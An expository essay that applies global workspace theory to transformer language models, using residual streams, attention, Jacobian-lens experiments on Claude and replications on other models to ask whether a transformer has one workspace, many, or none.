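# One workspace or many: token positions and attention heads in transformers

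## Global workspace theory and the parts of a transformer

Global workspace theory, introduced by the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars in 1988, is an account of how a mind makes information widely usable. On his account, a mind contains many specialised processes that run side by side, mostly outside awareness, and one small shared channel, the global workspace. Content that enters the workspace is broadcast to many processes, which can act on it even if they had no part in producing it. Baars drew on the blackboard system, an early artificial intelligence design in which independent programs posted their results in a common place for the others to pick up.

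A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, divides a text into pieces called tokens and keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Components called attention heads, many working at the same time, carry information from one position to another. Researchers have started to describe these networks in Baars's terms. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reported a workspace-like set of contents inside Claude, Anthropic's language model. They found it with the Jacobian lens, a method for reading internal vectors as words.

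Baars proposed that the mind has one workspace. It is much less clear how many a transformer has. It could have one for the whole text, one for each token position, several simultaneous broadcasts, or nothing that qualifies as a workspace.

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, the availability of a state for reasoning, speech and the control of action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. How many workspaces a transformer has is a functional question about access only, and answering it would not settle whether a language model experiences anything.

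### The theory in four conditions

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed Baars's proposal into a hypothesis about the brain, the global neuronal workspace. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) restate it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses Anthropic invited to the Claude study. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, reduce the theory to four conditions. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) describes the wider method their list belongs to, which is to draw indicators from theories of consciousness and check AI systems for them.

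The first condition is that the system has modules, which are specialised subsystems that do sophisticated work in parallel. Vision, language and motor control are the standard examples. Much of what they do never reaches awareness. For example, people recognise faces, parse sentences and keep their balance without attending to how they do it.

The workspace that connects the modules must also have a limited capacity. It holds less information than the modules could together supply, which creates a bottleneck. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) contrasts parallel processing inside the modules with serial processing in the workspace, and attributes the need for selective attention to the workspace's limited capacity. Dehaene and Naccache hold that the human workspace can attend to only one representation at a time, which they say explains why attending to one thing can delay the perception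 of another by hundreds of milliseconds.

Global broadcast, the third condition, means that the workspace's contents are sent to all the modules. Each module must be able to use what it receives, so *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020), a proposal for building a workspace out of neural networks, treats broadcast as translation from a shared format into the internal format of every other module. In the neuronal version of the theory, neurons with long-range fibres amplify a selected representation, sustain it and share it across the cortex. These neurons are found across the brain but are denser in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex.

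Finally, selection must depend on what the workspace already holds. In a well-known experiment, viewers of a film count the passes that one team makes with a ball, and many fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the players. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the counting instruction goes out to all the processors first, and information about the gorilla then loses the competition to enter the workspace, so viewers cannot report it. The same dependence lets a workspace carry out a task in several steps, because one content can determine which module supplies the next.

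The neuronal version adds that when a stimulus reaches awareness, brain activity changes abruptly after about 250 milliseconds, and a self-amplifying process spreads and sustains it across many regions. Dehaene and Naccache call this ignition. A stimulus below the threshold sets off a local wave of activity that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus produces the large response on some trials and the small one on others.

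None of these conditions includes a rule for counting workspaces. The theory was developed for human brains, where assuming a single workspace seemed harmless. Butlin and his co-authors warn that even for brains, the picture of modules around a hub is contested and probably idealised. Applying the theory to a transformer requires examining where the network stores information and which parts can access it.

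### One sentence through a decoder

Most current language models are decoders, which read a text from left to right and predict the next token. For example, given the unfinished sentence "Maria fed the dog because it was", a model's best guess for the next word might be "hungry". If each word is one token, the sentence has seven positions and "hungry" would take the eighth.

The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In the classic design, it also adds a vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The result is the starting value of that position's residual stream, the vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of its starting value and everything the layers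 so far have added, and it does no processing of its own. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) makes explicit that each position has its own stream. The example therefore has seven streams.

The seven vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each layer has a group of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

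An attention head works in three steps. From each position's vector it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. At the position of "it", say, the head compares the query with the keys of the available positions and turns the matches into weights, which are positive and add up to one (the function that does this is the softmax). It then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at "it". A head that connects pronouns with nouns would put most of its weight on "dog", and information about the dog would then be present at "it" as well. In symbols, the output of one head at position $i$ is

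$$H_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V z_j ,$$

where $z_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. Elhage and colleagues draw attention to the division of labour in this formula. The weights $A$ determine which positions the information comes from, and the matrices determine what the head takes from each position and how it writes it at the destination.

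"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" shows that the heads in a layer are independent of one another. The usual presentation concatenates the outputs of all the heads and multiplies the result by one large matrix. That matrix can be split into one block per head, so the output is exactly the same as if each head multiplied its own output by its block and added the product to the stream separately.

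In Baars's theory, attention selects what enters the workspace, while in a transformer it is the matching of queries with keys. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* warns that these two uses of the word differ in important ways. Any claim that a head's weighting amounts to selection in Baars's sense therefore needs an argument.

The MLP is an ordinary feedforward network. It transforms the vector at one position and adds the result to that position's stream, without using the vectors at other positions. Its learned weights are the same at all seven positions, so each layer runs one MLP seven times on seven different vectors.

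Leaving out some rescaling steps, a whole layer comes to two additions. Write $z_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, with $z_i^{(0)}$ as the starting value. Then

$$\tilde z_i^{(l)} = z_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_{h} H^{(l,h)}\!\left(z_i^{(l-1)};\ \{z_j^{(l-1)}\}_{j \le i}\right)$$

$$z_i^{(l)} = \tilde z_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\!\left(\tilde z_i^{(l)}\right)$$

The first line adds the contributions of all the heads $h$ in the layer, and the second adds the contribution of the MLP. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "was" by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and "hungry" is among the most probable tokens.

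Each layer only adds to the stream, so what it writes stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it. The stream can be wide, from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and different layers can use different subspaces of it without interfering with each other. But it is still crowded, because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions through which they must pass information by a hundred to one. This is a bottleneck of some kind, but it is unclear whether it is the kind the theory requires, since the stream is as wide in the middle of the network as at the start.

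### What can be read where

The condition $j \le i$ in the formulas is causal masking, the rule that a position may read only from itself and earlier positions. The rule is needed because the model is trained to predict every token of a text in parallel, and a position that could read later tokens would copy the answer instead of predicting it. In the example, the stream at "fed" never contains anything about who or what Maria fed, because "dog" comes two words later and cannot affect an earlier stream.

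In these equations, attention in layer $m$ at position $i$ reads only the vectors $z_j^{(m-1)}$ for $j \le i$, which are the contents of the streams up to and including position $i$ as they enter layer $m$. Suppose that a head in layer 10 copies information about the dog into the stream at "it". The layer-10 heads at "was" run at the same time, so they read the stream at "it" as it was before the copying. From layer 11 onwards, heads at "was" can read the copied information there.

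So information travels forward through the text and upward through the layers, never back down. When the model works on "was" in layer 3, it cannot use what layer 40 worked out at "dog", even if that calculation has already finished. Attention cannot read the last layer's output at all, so that output can affect later positions only through the token the model chooses, which re-enters at the bottom as a new embedding. Gurnee and colleagues describe the two directions as two dimensions of time, which are less cleanly separated in the brain's recurrent activity. They suggest that a model may be able to extend its thinking beyond its fixed number of layers by writing and re-reading tokens, though this tightly limits how much information gets through at each step.

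Masking also helps models generate text efficiently. Each new token needs one forward pass, or one run through all the layers. Once the model has produced "hungry", that word becomes position eight, and the next pass must compute its stream. The seven earlier streams cannot have changed, because nothing in them depends on later words. The program therefore stores the keys and values that each layer computed for them in a key-value cache. Position eight reads these stored copies, which saves work without changing the results. For seven tokens and 96 layers, the cache has 672 entries, each with the keys and values for one position in one layer.

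The cache stores keys and values, which are projections of each position's residual stream rather than the full stream. These projections are often only 64 or 128 dimensions wide for a single head, so each head gives later positions access to only part of the stream at an earlier one. If no head's projections capture some feature of the stream at "dog", later positions cannot read that feature, even though the masking rule permits it. The learned weights therefore determine how much of the permitted access the model uses.

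### Three ways of counting

To ask whether a transformer has one workspace or many is to ask three questions at once.

One question is how many stores, or places that hold contents, there are. At each depth the example has seven vectors, which could be counted as seven stores or as one store with seven slots. Physical separation does not settle the count, since the neuronal workspace spans several regions of the cortex and its proponents still count it as one.

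Another question is how many different sets of contents there are. Two stores can hold the same content, as when an attention head copies information about the dog from the position of "dog" to the position of "it". A single store can also hold several unrelated contents in different subspaces.

The remaining question is how many sets of consumers there are, where a consumer is any component that reads a content and uses it in further processing. The MLP of layer 20 is one set of learned weights, but the model runs it at every position. We can count the weights as one consumer that handles the contents of all seven positions, or count each run as a separate consumer that receives one vector. Much of the disagreement about transformers depends on which way people count.

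The number of stores, sets of contents, and groups of consumers can vary separately. Suppose an office has the same agenda on two whiteboards and everybody looks at both. It has two stores, one set of contents, and one group of consumers. Another office has a single whiteboard, but the sales team uses the left half, the accountants use the right, and neither looks at the other's half. That office has one store, two sets of contents, and two groups of consumers. Most people would say that only the first office shares its information, which suggests that the number of stores matters less than who can use which information together.

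### Co-access as a working test

Co-access turns that thought into a test. Two contents belong to the same workspace to the extent that the same consumers can use them jointly. Joint use is more than receiving both. It requires that the effect of one content on the consumer's output depends on the other. If $f$ is the consumer's output, $a$ and $a'$ are alternative contents of one kind and $b$ and $b'$ alternative contents of another, then the consumer uses them jointly when

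$$f(a,b) - f(a',b) \;\neq\; f(a,b') - f(a',b').$$

In the example, changing "watched" to "fed" should make "hungry" a much better continuation when the object is a dog, but should do very little for "hungry" when the object is a fire. A component at "was" that shows this pattern in its own output has combined the contents "fed" and "dog". In a different model, one head might raise the score of "hungry" whenever it detects "fed", and another whenever it detects "dog". The total could still favour the right word, because the heads' outputs add up in the residual stream, yet neither head would have combined the two contents. The test therefore applies to single consumers, and a correct answer from the whole model is weak evidence of co-access.

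Split-brain patients are the classic human case in which co-access fails. Surgeons have cut the main connection between their hemispheres, so each hemisphere can respond to things that the other cannot use. Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether a suitably partitioned language model could have two workspaces that sometimes disagree in the same way.

The test has limits. Its result is a matter of degree, since two contents can share many consumers or few. It also need not sort contents into separate groups, because $a$ may be usable with $b$, and $b$ with $c$, while no consumer can use $a$ with $c$. The result depends on the time span too. Two contents that nothing can combine within one forward pass may become usable together a few tokens later, once the model has written both down. Finally, co-access measures unity but doesn't show that the unified thing is a workspace. A library lets any reader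 combine any two books, yet it has no bottleneck and broadcasts nothing. The four conditions are still needed to establish that something is a workspace.

The published idea closest to co-access comes from Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long. They distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream of them, and a stream from a workspace in the full sense of the theory. A stream needs a source of cohesion, such as mechanisms that all its members interact with. They look for cohesion in whether the stream's current contents influence what enters next, and in the effects its contents have elsewhere. Co-access concerns only those effects, so it is easier to apply to a transformer, where nobody yet has a full account of how contents get in.

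### The four answers

One answer is that the whole context forms a single workspace, because later processing can still access the information held at earlier positions. A second is that each token position has its own workspace, the vector that successive layers at that position read and add to; Gurnee and colleagues write of a "per-token-position workspace". A third is that the broadcasts occur in the attention heads. Each head carries its own selection of information to its own receivers, so many broadcasts happen at once in every layer. The last answer is that a transformer has representations it can report and reason with, but no common channel that unites them, and therefore no workspace.

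## How a workspace was looked for inside Claude

All four answers have to account for the experiments that Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. People can usually put into words the information that is widely available in their minds, so the team first looked for internal vectors that dispose Claude to say particular words. They then tested whether those vectors also do the other things a workspace is supposed to do. Because the search selected vectors for their link with speech, the tests of reasoning and flexible use are more informative. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the team repeated the main ones on a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, and a larger one, Opus 4.5.

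### Building the Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the vector at some position partway up the network by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well near the top of the network but often produces gibberish lower down, because the later layers add to the residual stream and also change the coordinates in which it represents things.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, includes an estimate of what the remaining layers would do. Take "Maria fed the dog because it was" again, and suppose that someone adds a tiny vector $\delta$ to the stream at "dog" as it leaves layer $\ell$. The change passes through the later layers, where MLPs transform it and attention heads carry it to "because", "it" and "was". At the top of the network, the streams at "dog" and at the three later positions all come out slightly different. If the push is small enough,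 each of these differences is a linear function of it:

$$\delta h_{\text{final},t'} \;\approx\; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta .$$

Here $t$ is the position that receives the push and $t'$ is a position where its effect appears. The fraction is a Jacobian, a square matrix with one row and one column for each dimension of the stream. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the change in dimension $a$ at the top per unit change in dimension $b$ at layer $\ell$. Causal masking makes the matrix zero when $t'$ comes before "dog".

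A single Jacobian mixes two things. It reflects what a content generally inclines the model to say, and also what this particular sentence happens to do with it. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles Claude's training data, and over the positions within them:

$$J_\ell \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

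This gives one matrix per layer. In practice, the program sums the final streams at all positions before differentiating. As *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) explains, the derivative is then summed over current and later target positions and averaged only over source positions. For sequences of equal length, this differs from an average over all pairs of positions by a constant factor, which the rescaling in the next formula removes.

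To read a vector $h_\ell$, one applies the matrix and then the model's own last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that comes before it. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the vector disposes the model to say, at this position or later, on average over many contexts. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula is the logit lens.

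An independent explainer, *J-Space* (2026), compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before words for body parts, such as "legs" and "claws", replace it.

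Much of the advantage seems to come from including later positions in the average. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes this point in his invited commentary, noting that versions of the lens restricted to a single position do only slightly better than the logit lens on the study's benchmarks. He explains this with an example of factual recall. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball along with much else it has stored about him, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that counts only the next word will tend to miss basketball, while one that also counts later words can detect it.

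### J-space and the coordinate swap

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, the direction in the stream that belongs to one token at layer $\ell$. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any activation, and in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict their J-space to vectors that can be built from a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. They chose 25 because, when they added J-lens vectors to a reconstruction until the next one helped less than a random direction would, the median stopping point in Claude's middle layers was about 25.

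*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a follow-up study of how attention brings content into verbalizable form, describes J-space as a union of cones. It avoids the word "subspace" because the sum of two vectors in J-space can fall outside it, which cannot happen in a subspace. If one vector takes 25 words to build and another takes 25 different ones, their sum may take 50, which puts it outside J-space. J-space also has no location of its own in the network. Its definition takes one vector from one position in one layer and splits it into the nearest point in J-space and a remainder. The J-space part is small. With 25 words, it never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

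Reading a word off a vector does not show that the model uses it. The coordinate swap tests this by exchanging one word for another in the middle of a forward pass. Let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ hold the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The coordinates $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, are the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to $h$. A function $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts, and the new vector is

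$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

If $h$ contains five units of "spider" and one of "ant", the swap subtracts four units of $v_s$ and adds four units of $v_t$. The part of $h$ perpendicular to both vectors doesn't change, and the later layers run as usual on the altered stream.

### What the swaps changed

In the simplest test, Claude had to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at all token positions, Claude named rugby instead. Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the substitute among the model's five most probable answers in 88% of trials.

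That figure is not very surprising alone, since the team had chosen these vectors for their effect on speech. A comparison with other representations of the same concept is more informative. The researchers recorded Claude's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part carried only 6–7% of the variance, but when both parts were scaled to the same size, swaps along it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's successes disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, which prevented the remainder from regenerating the word in later layers.

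Instructions can also bring content into J-space. Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, and in the middle of the word "crookedly" the J-lens showed "orange". When Claude was told to work out $3^2-2$ while copying, the J-lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven". The copied text contained nothing about fruit or arithmetic.

The reasoning tests used prompts whose answer depends on an unstated step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders to eight. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps made the answer that fit the new word the most probable one in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for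 both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A simpler explanation is that the vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", so the swap would insert the new answer directly, without a second step of reasoning. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should work at the same depth, but the animal swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network. The researchers also derived a representation of each unstated step without the J-lens, using prompts that imply the same thing in different words, and again split it into a J-space part and a remainder. On 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part redirected the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers blocked its route through J-space. For two-step questions, then, a small part of the representation seems to have most of the causal effect on the answer.

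Broadcast requires that many processes can use the same content. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, replacing "France" with "China", in prompts that asked for the country's capital, its language and its continent. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The full test covered sixteen such functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. The appropriate new answer came first in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

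The 76 successes were spread unevenly across categories. Countries accounted for 42 of them, out of 48 attempts, and number words for none. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept had only weakly matched its J-lens vector. Claude may handle small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them in a way that does not line up with the vectors for number words. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. The evidence that many functions share one representation is strong for countries and much weaker for the other categories.

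Other tasks seem not to depend on J-space. The researchers gave Claude passages in a language that the text never named, and set tasks that all required knowing the language. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. Over eight passages, the answers about the language and the author followed the swap in essentially every trial, while performance on the other two tasks hardly changed. The J-lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks.

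*J-Space* concludes that the model has two components or routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and another for report and flexible reasoning. Another explanation is possible, because the swap covered only the tokens of the question. The streams over the passage kept their contents, and attention heads could have read "Spanish" from them while Claude wrote the continuation. In that case the tasks would differ in which positions they read from, and they might all use J-space.

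A companion experiment is less open to this objection because its swaps covered every position. Claude read passages with lines of a fixed width and had to continue them, which requires a running count of characters. No numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. So Claude evidently keeps a count in a form the J-lens does not detect, and puts it into J-space when it needs the count to answer a question.

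The team also removed J-space contents in bulk by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a band of layers, except those for words Claude was about to say anyway. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly dropped. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what J-space would otherwise have held.

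### The layers involved

The J-lens works better at some depths than at others. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered each by its depth as a percentage, from 0 to 100. They place the workspace between about layers 38 and 92. The sampled layers are roughly four points apart, so the boundaries are no more precise than that.

Several measurements change at these boundaries. Below layer 38, the word lists look nearly random, and the J-lens vectors occupy only a small number of dimensions. Inside the band, the lists are sharply peaked, and the top word tends to stay the same across neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the J-lens mostly shows the token the model is about to produce.

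Layers within the band also differ. In one experiment, Claude read a sentence that implied a country, for instance by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either that country or a different one. Deleting the vector for "France" at layers 38 to 54 barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. Deleting the vector at layers 75 to 92 made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The earlier representation seems to help Claude hold the word back, while the later one seems to help Claude say it. Counting workspaces by token position therefore does not settle whether the band at a single position acts as one store.

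The lower boundary could be an artefact of the J-lens. An averaged linear map that starts near the bottom must approximate many more layers, so it may miss contents that are there. However, a test with ambiguous inputs that did not rely on the J-lens also found a change at around layer 38, which is evidence against this explanation.

### Replications on other models

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, which should reduce accuracy only slightly, because ten prompts did almost as well as a thousand in the original study. They left out the first four tokens of each prompt because the vectors there were unusually large.

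The results were mixed. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold something in mind had a moderate effect. The team could recover and alter unstated steps in multilingual prompts, and the J-lens also worked on prompts containing typing errors. The layers fell into bands, though less cleanly than in Claude, and the middle region looked like two or three overlapping bands. Tests on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this may be due to mistakes by his team or to the weaker model.

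The most important discrepancy between the Qwen and Claude results is on the two-step questions. Swapping the unstated step redirected Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. In Claude, the difference in timing between these two swaps was the main reason to believe that the model computes the step first and then uses it. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and that Qwen's vectors for pairs like France and Paris are so closely related that editing one partly edits the other. He is still persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. He takes no strong position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

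The method may not help at all on much smaller models. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and left open whether small ones have a comparable structure.

### Why the tests do not settle the number

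Two features of the method prevent these experiments from establishing that there is only one workspace, although the study's title uses the singular "a global workspace".

A single lens serves every position in a layer, because the average in $J_\ell$ runs over all source positions. If this one matrix yields "animal" at both "dog" and "it", the two streams represent the concept in a similar way. That is a real finding about format, since training could have produced a different code for each kind of position. But positions that share a format could still be separate stores. And if some positions did use their own code, the averaging would blur it, and the lens would probably show noise there. Gurnee and colleagues report that they cannot make sense of some readouts and do not know whether the lens is at fault.

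Most of the swaps also changed every position at once. If Claude has one workspace containing "France", and all later processing reads from it, the swap changes "France" to "China" and the answer changes. If each of seven positions instead has a private workspace with its own copy of "France", the swap changes all seven copies and the answer changes in the same way. The result therefore cannot favour either hypothesis.

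Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the France swap rules out separate copies, because the edit would have changed at most one of the answers if Claude stored the country separately for each kind of question. This is evidence against copies in different formats, such as one for looking up capitals and another for looking up languages, but not against copies in the same format at different positions, because the edit reached all of them.

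Each question in the France test was also a separate prompt, and so a separate run of the network. The components that look up capitals and the ones that look up languages never had to read the same "France" in the same forward pass. The experiment shows that many components can use content in this format, which broadcast requires, but not that one instance of the content reaches them all. It also doesn't settle co-access. The effect of changing the country depended on the question, but the researchers measured this only in the whole model's answer.

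To tell one workspace from many copies, an experimenter would have to edit a single position and see which later processing changes. Nanda's team has a small result of this kind. In Qwen, their J-lens showed Chinese phrases meaning roughly "what does this mean" at the ends of ambiguous sentences, including puns. When they pushed the streams away from these phrases at the final punctuation mark and the formatting tokens after it, the model recognised puns less often, but pushing at any one position alone had no effect. Several positions may therefore have held copies that later processing could use interchangeably, although a push at a single position may have been too weak.

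## The view that the whole context is one workspace

When a user asks about any clause in a long contract, a model can usually combine it with another clause from twenty pages earlier. A simple explanation is that the whole context is a single workspace. The seven residual streams of "Maria fed the dog because it was" would then be parts of one store.

Much of a transformer's design supports this view. Every layer applies the same weights at every position, so the components that could use a content at "dog" could also use it at "was". The streams seem to represent many concepts in a similar way, since one J-lens can read them all. Attention also gives each position access to what earlier positions have computed. Dehaene and Naccache remark in their invited commentary that past tokens are "equally and jointly available" to attention, however far back they are. They were contrasting Claude's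 sense of time with an animal's, not arguing for a single workspace. Still, co-access requires joint availability, although joint availability is not enough for joint use.

The "Michael Jordan" example from Nanda's commentary shows how this could work. If one later sentence is about Jordan's sport and another about his city, the model can use the facts it retrieved at his name for both. This is close to broadcast in Baars's sense, because the content is available to processes that had no part in producing it.

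### Contents that outlast a token

If each position dealt only with its own token, it would be odd to call them all one workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by taking the top word in the J-lens readout at one position and checking how often the same word was on top a few positions away. Some words come out on top often, which would produce matches between any two positions, so the team compared the rate with the rate after shuffling the positions. If $w_{\ell,t}$ is the top word at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $\pi(t)$ is a position picked at random, the measure amounts to

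$$A_\ell(\Delta) = \log P\big(w_{\ell,t} = w_{\ell,t+\Delta}\big) - \log P\big(w_{\ell,t} = w_{\ell,\pi(t)}\big).$$

A value of zero means that neighbours agree no more often than random pairs do.

The measure stays near zero in the early layers, rises sharply at around layer 38, peaks in the middle of the network and falls towards zero in the last few layers. So in the band where the J-lens shows workspace-like contents, neighbouring positions tend to share the same top concept even though their tokens differ.

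In a second experiment, a change of category ended this persistence. Claude read lists of 80 words in four blocks of 20, with one category per block, such as animals or colours. A category's words appeared in the J-lens soon after its block began, stayed there throughout the block, and disappeared within a few words of the next block's start. Individual words remained long after Claude had read them, so the change of category must have displaced them, rather than the passage of tokens alone. The readout also included animals that Claude had not read yet, which suggests that Claude was representing the category more than the separate words.

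In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache draw on this kind of result. They think the count of about 25 words active in J-space at once overstates its contents, because many of the words are facets of the same object or scene. They suggest the whole set may be best understood as a single "state of mind", which changes abruptly when the topic does. Their remark is about the words active at one position in the text. It would support a single workspace for the whole context only if neighbouring positions shared one state of mind, rather than each having a matching one of its own.

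Neighbouring positions could also represent the same topic because their contexts are almost identical. The 500th position can attend to 500 tokens, and the 501st can attend to the same 500 and one more. Two positions that each computed the topic independently would usually reach the same result, just as two thermometers in one garden show similar temperatures without being connected.

The same doubt applies to a test in which users asked Claude, in seven prompts, to think of an item without revealing it yet. The answer Claude later gave was usually at or near the top of the J-lens while Claude was still reading the request. Claude may have chosen early and kept its choice, or it may have chosen twice and reached the same result because the prompt was the same. A single workspace would produce this agreement between positions, but only an intervention can show whether the positions depend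 on each other.

### Two dimensions of time

Another view is that a single workspace can have different contents at different positions. A person may think of a dog and, a second later, of its dinner, and nobody concludes that the person has two workspaces. Successive positions might likewise be successive moments of one workspace.

This view depends on what counts as time in a transformer. Gurnee and colleagues count two dimensions of time, depth and sequence. Along depth, later layers read what earlier layers wrote at the same position, and along the sequence, attention passes contents to later positions.

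The two dimensions do not combine into an ordinary timeline. Let $(i,\ell)$ stand for the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Within one forward pass, $(i,\ell)$ can affect a different state $(j,m)$ only if

$$i \le j \quad\text{and}\quad \ell < m .$$

As a result, the stream at "dog" after layer 40 and the stream at "was" after layer 3 cannot affect each other. Neither state comes before the other, whereas on a timeline, one of any two moments is earlier. Anyone who wants to describe how the workspace changes over time has to decide whether to treat layers or token positions as time.

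If depth is time, each layer is a moment, and at each moment the workspace stretches across all the positions. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so its workspace would go through 96 moments for a prompt of any length. This matches how hardware processes a prompt, with all the positions passing through a layer together. However, causal masking prevents information from moving to earlier positions. If "Maria" comes before "dog", nothing that arises at "dog" can reach "Maria", so the parts of this workspace would not share their contents equally.

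If positions in the sequence are treated as moments in time, masking is no longer a difficulty, because it only prevents later moments from affecting earlier ones, as in minds. A person's successive thoughts seem to belong to one workspace because the same processes can use all of them and each state helps shape the next. A transformer meets the first condition if its shared weights count as one set of processes. It meets the second only in part, because information never travels back down the layers.

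When Claude writes verse, successive positions can work toward the same rhyme. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night," and asked for the next line of the couplet. At the start of the second line, before Claude had written any of it, the J-lens showed "fight". Claude then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. One natural way to describe this is as a single plan that lasts for several tokens, but this swap, too, covered every position, so it doesn't rule out a separate copy of the plan at each.

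Butlin and his co-authors ask a related question about what would have any experience in a language model. It might be a single forward pass, or the model's states might be integrated across many tokens. The forward pass is an awkward unit for counting workspaces because a key-value cache changes how many positions each pass computes but not the resulting vectors. The number of workspaces should not depend on whether a program uses a cache.

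### Generation as a loop

During generation, the word the model chooses at one position becomes its input at the next, where every layer can respond to it. Dehaene and Naccache call this a "dynamic loop", which can link the present contents of J-space with past and future output. They think it may partly make up for the lack of recurrent activity within a forward pass. They also note that Claude, when asked to talk to itself, produces a stream of words resembling mind wandering, and that deleting J-space contents disrupts this stream.

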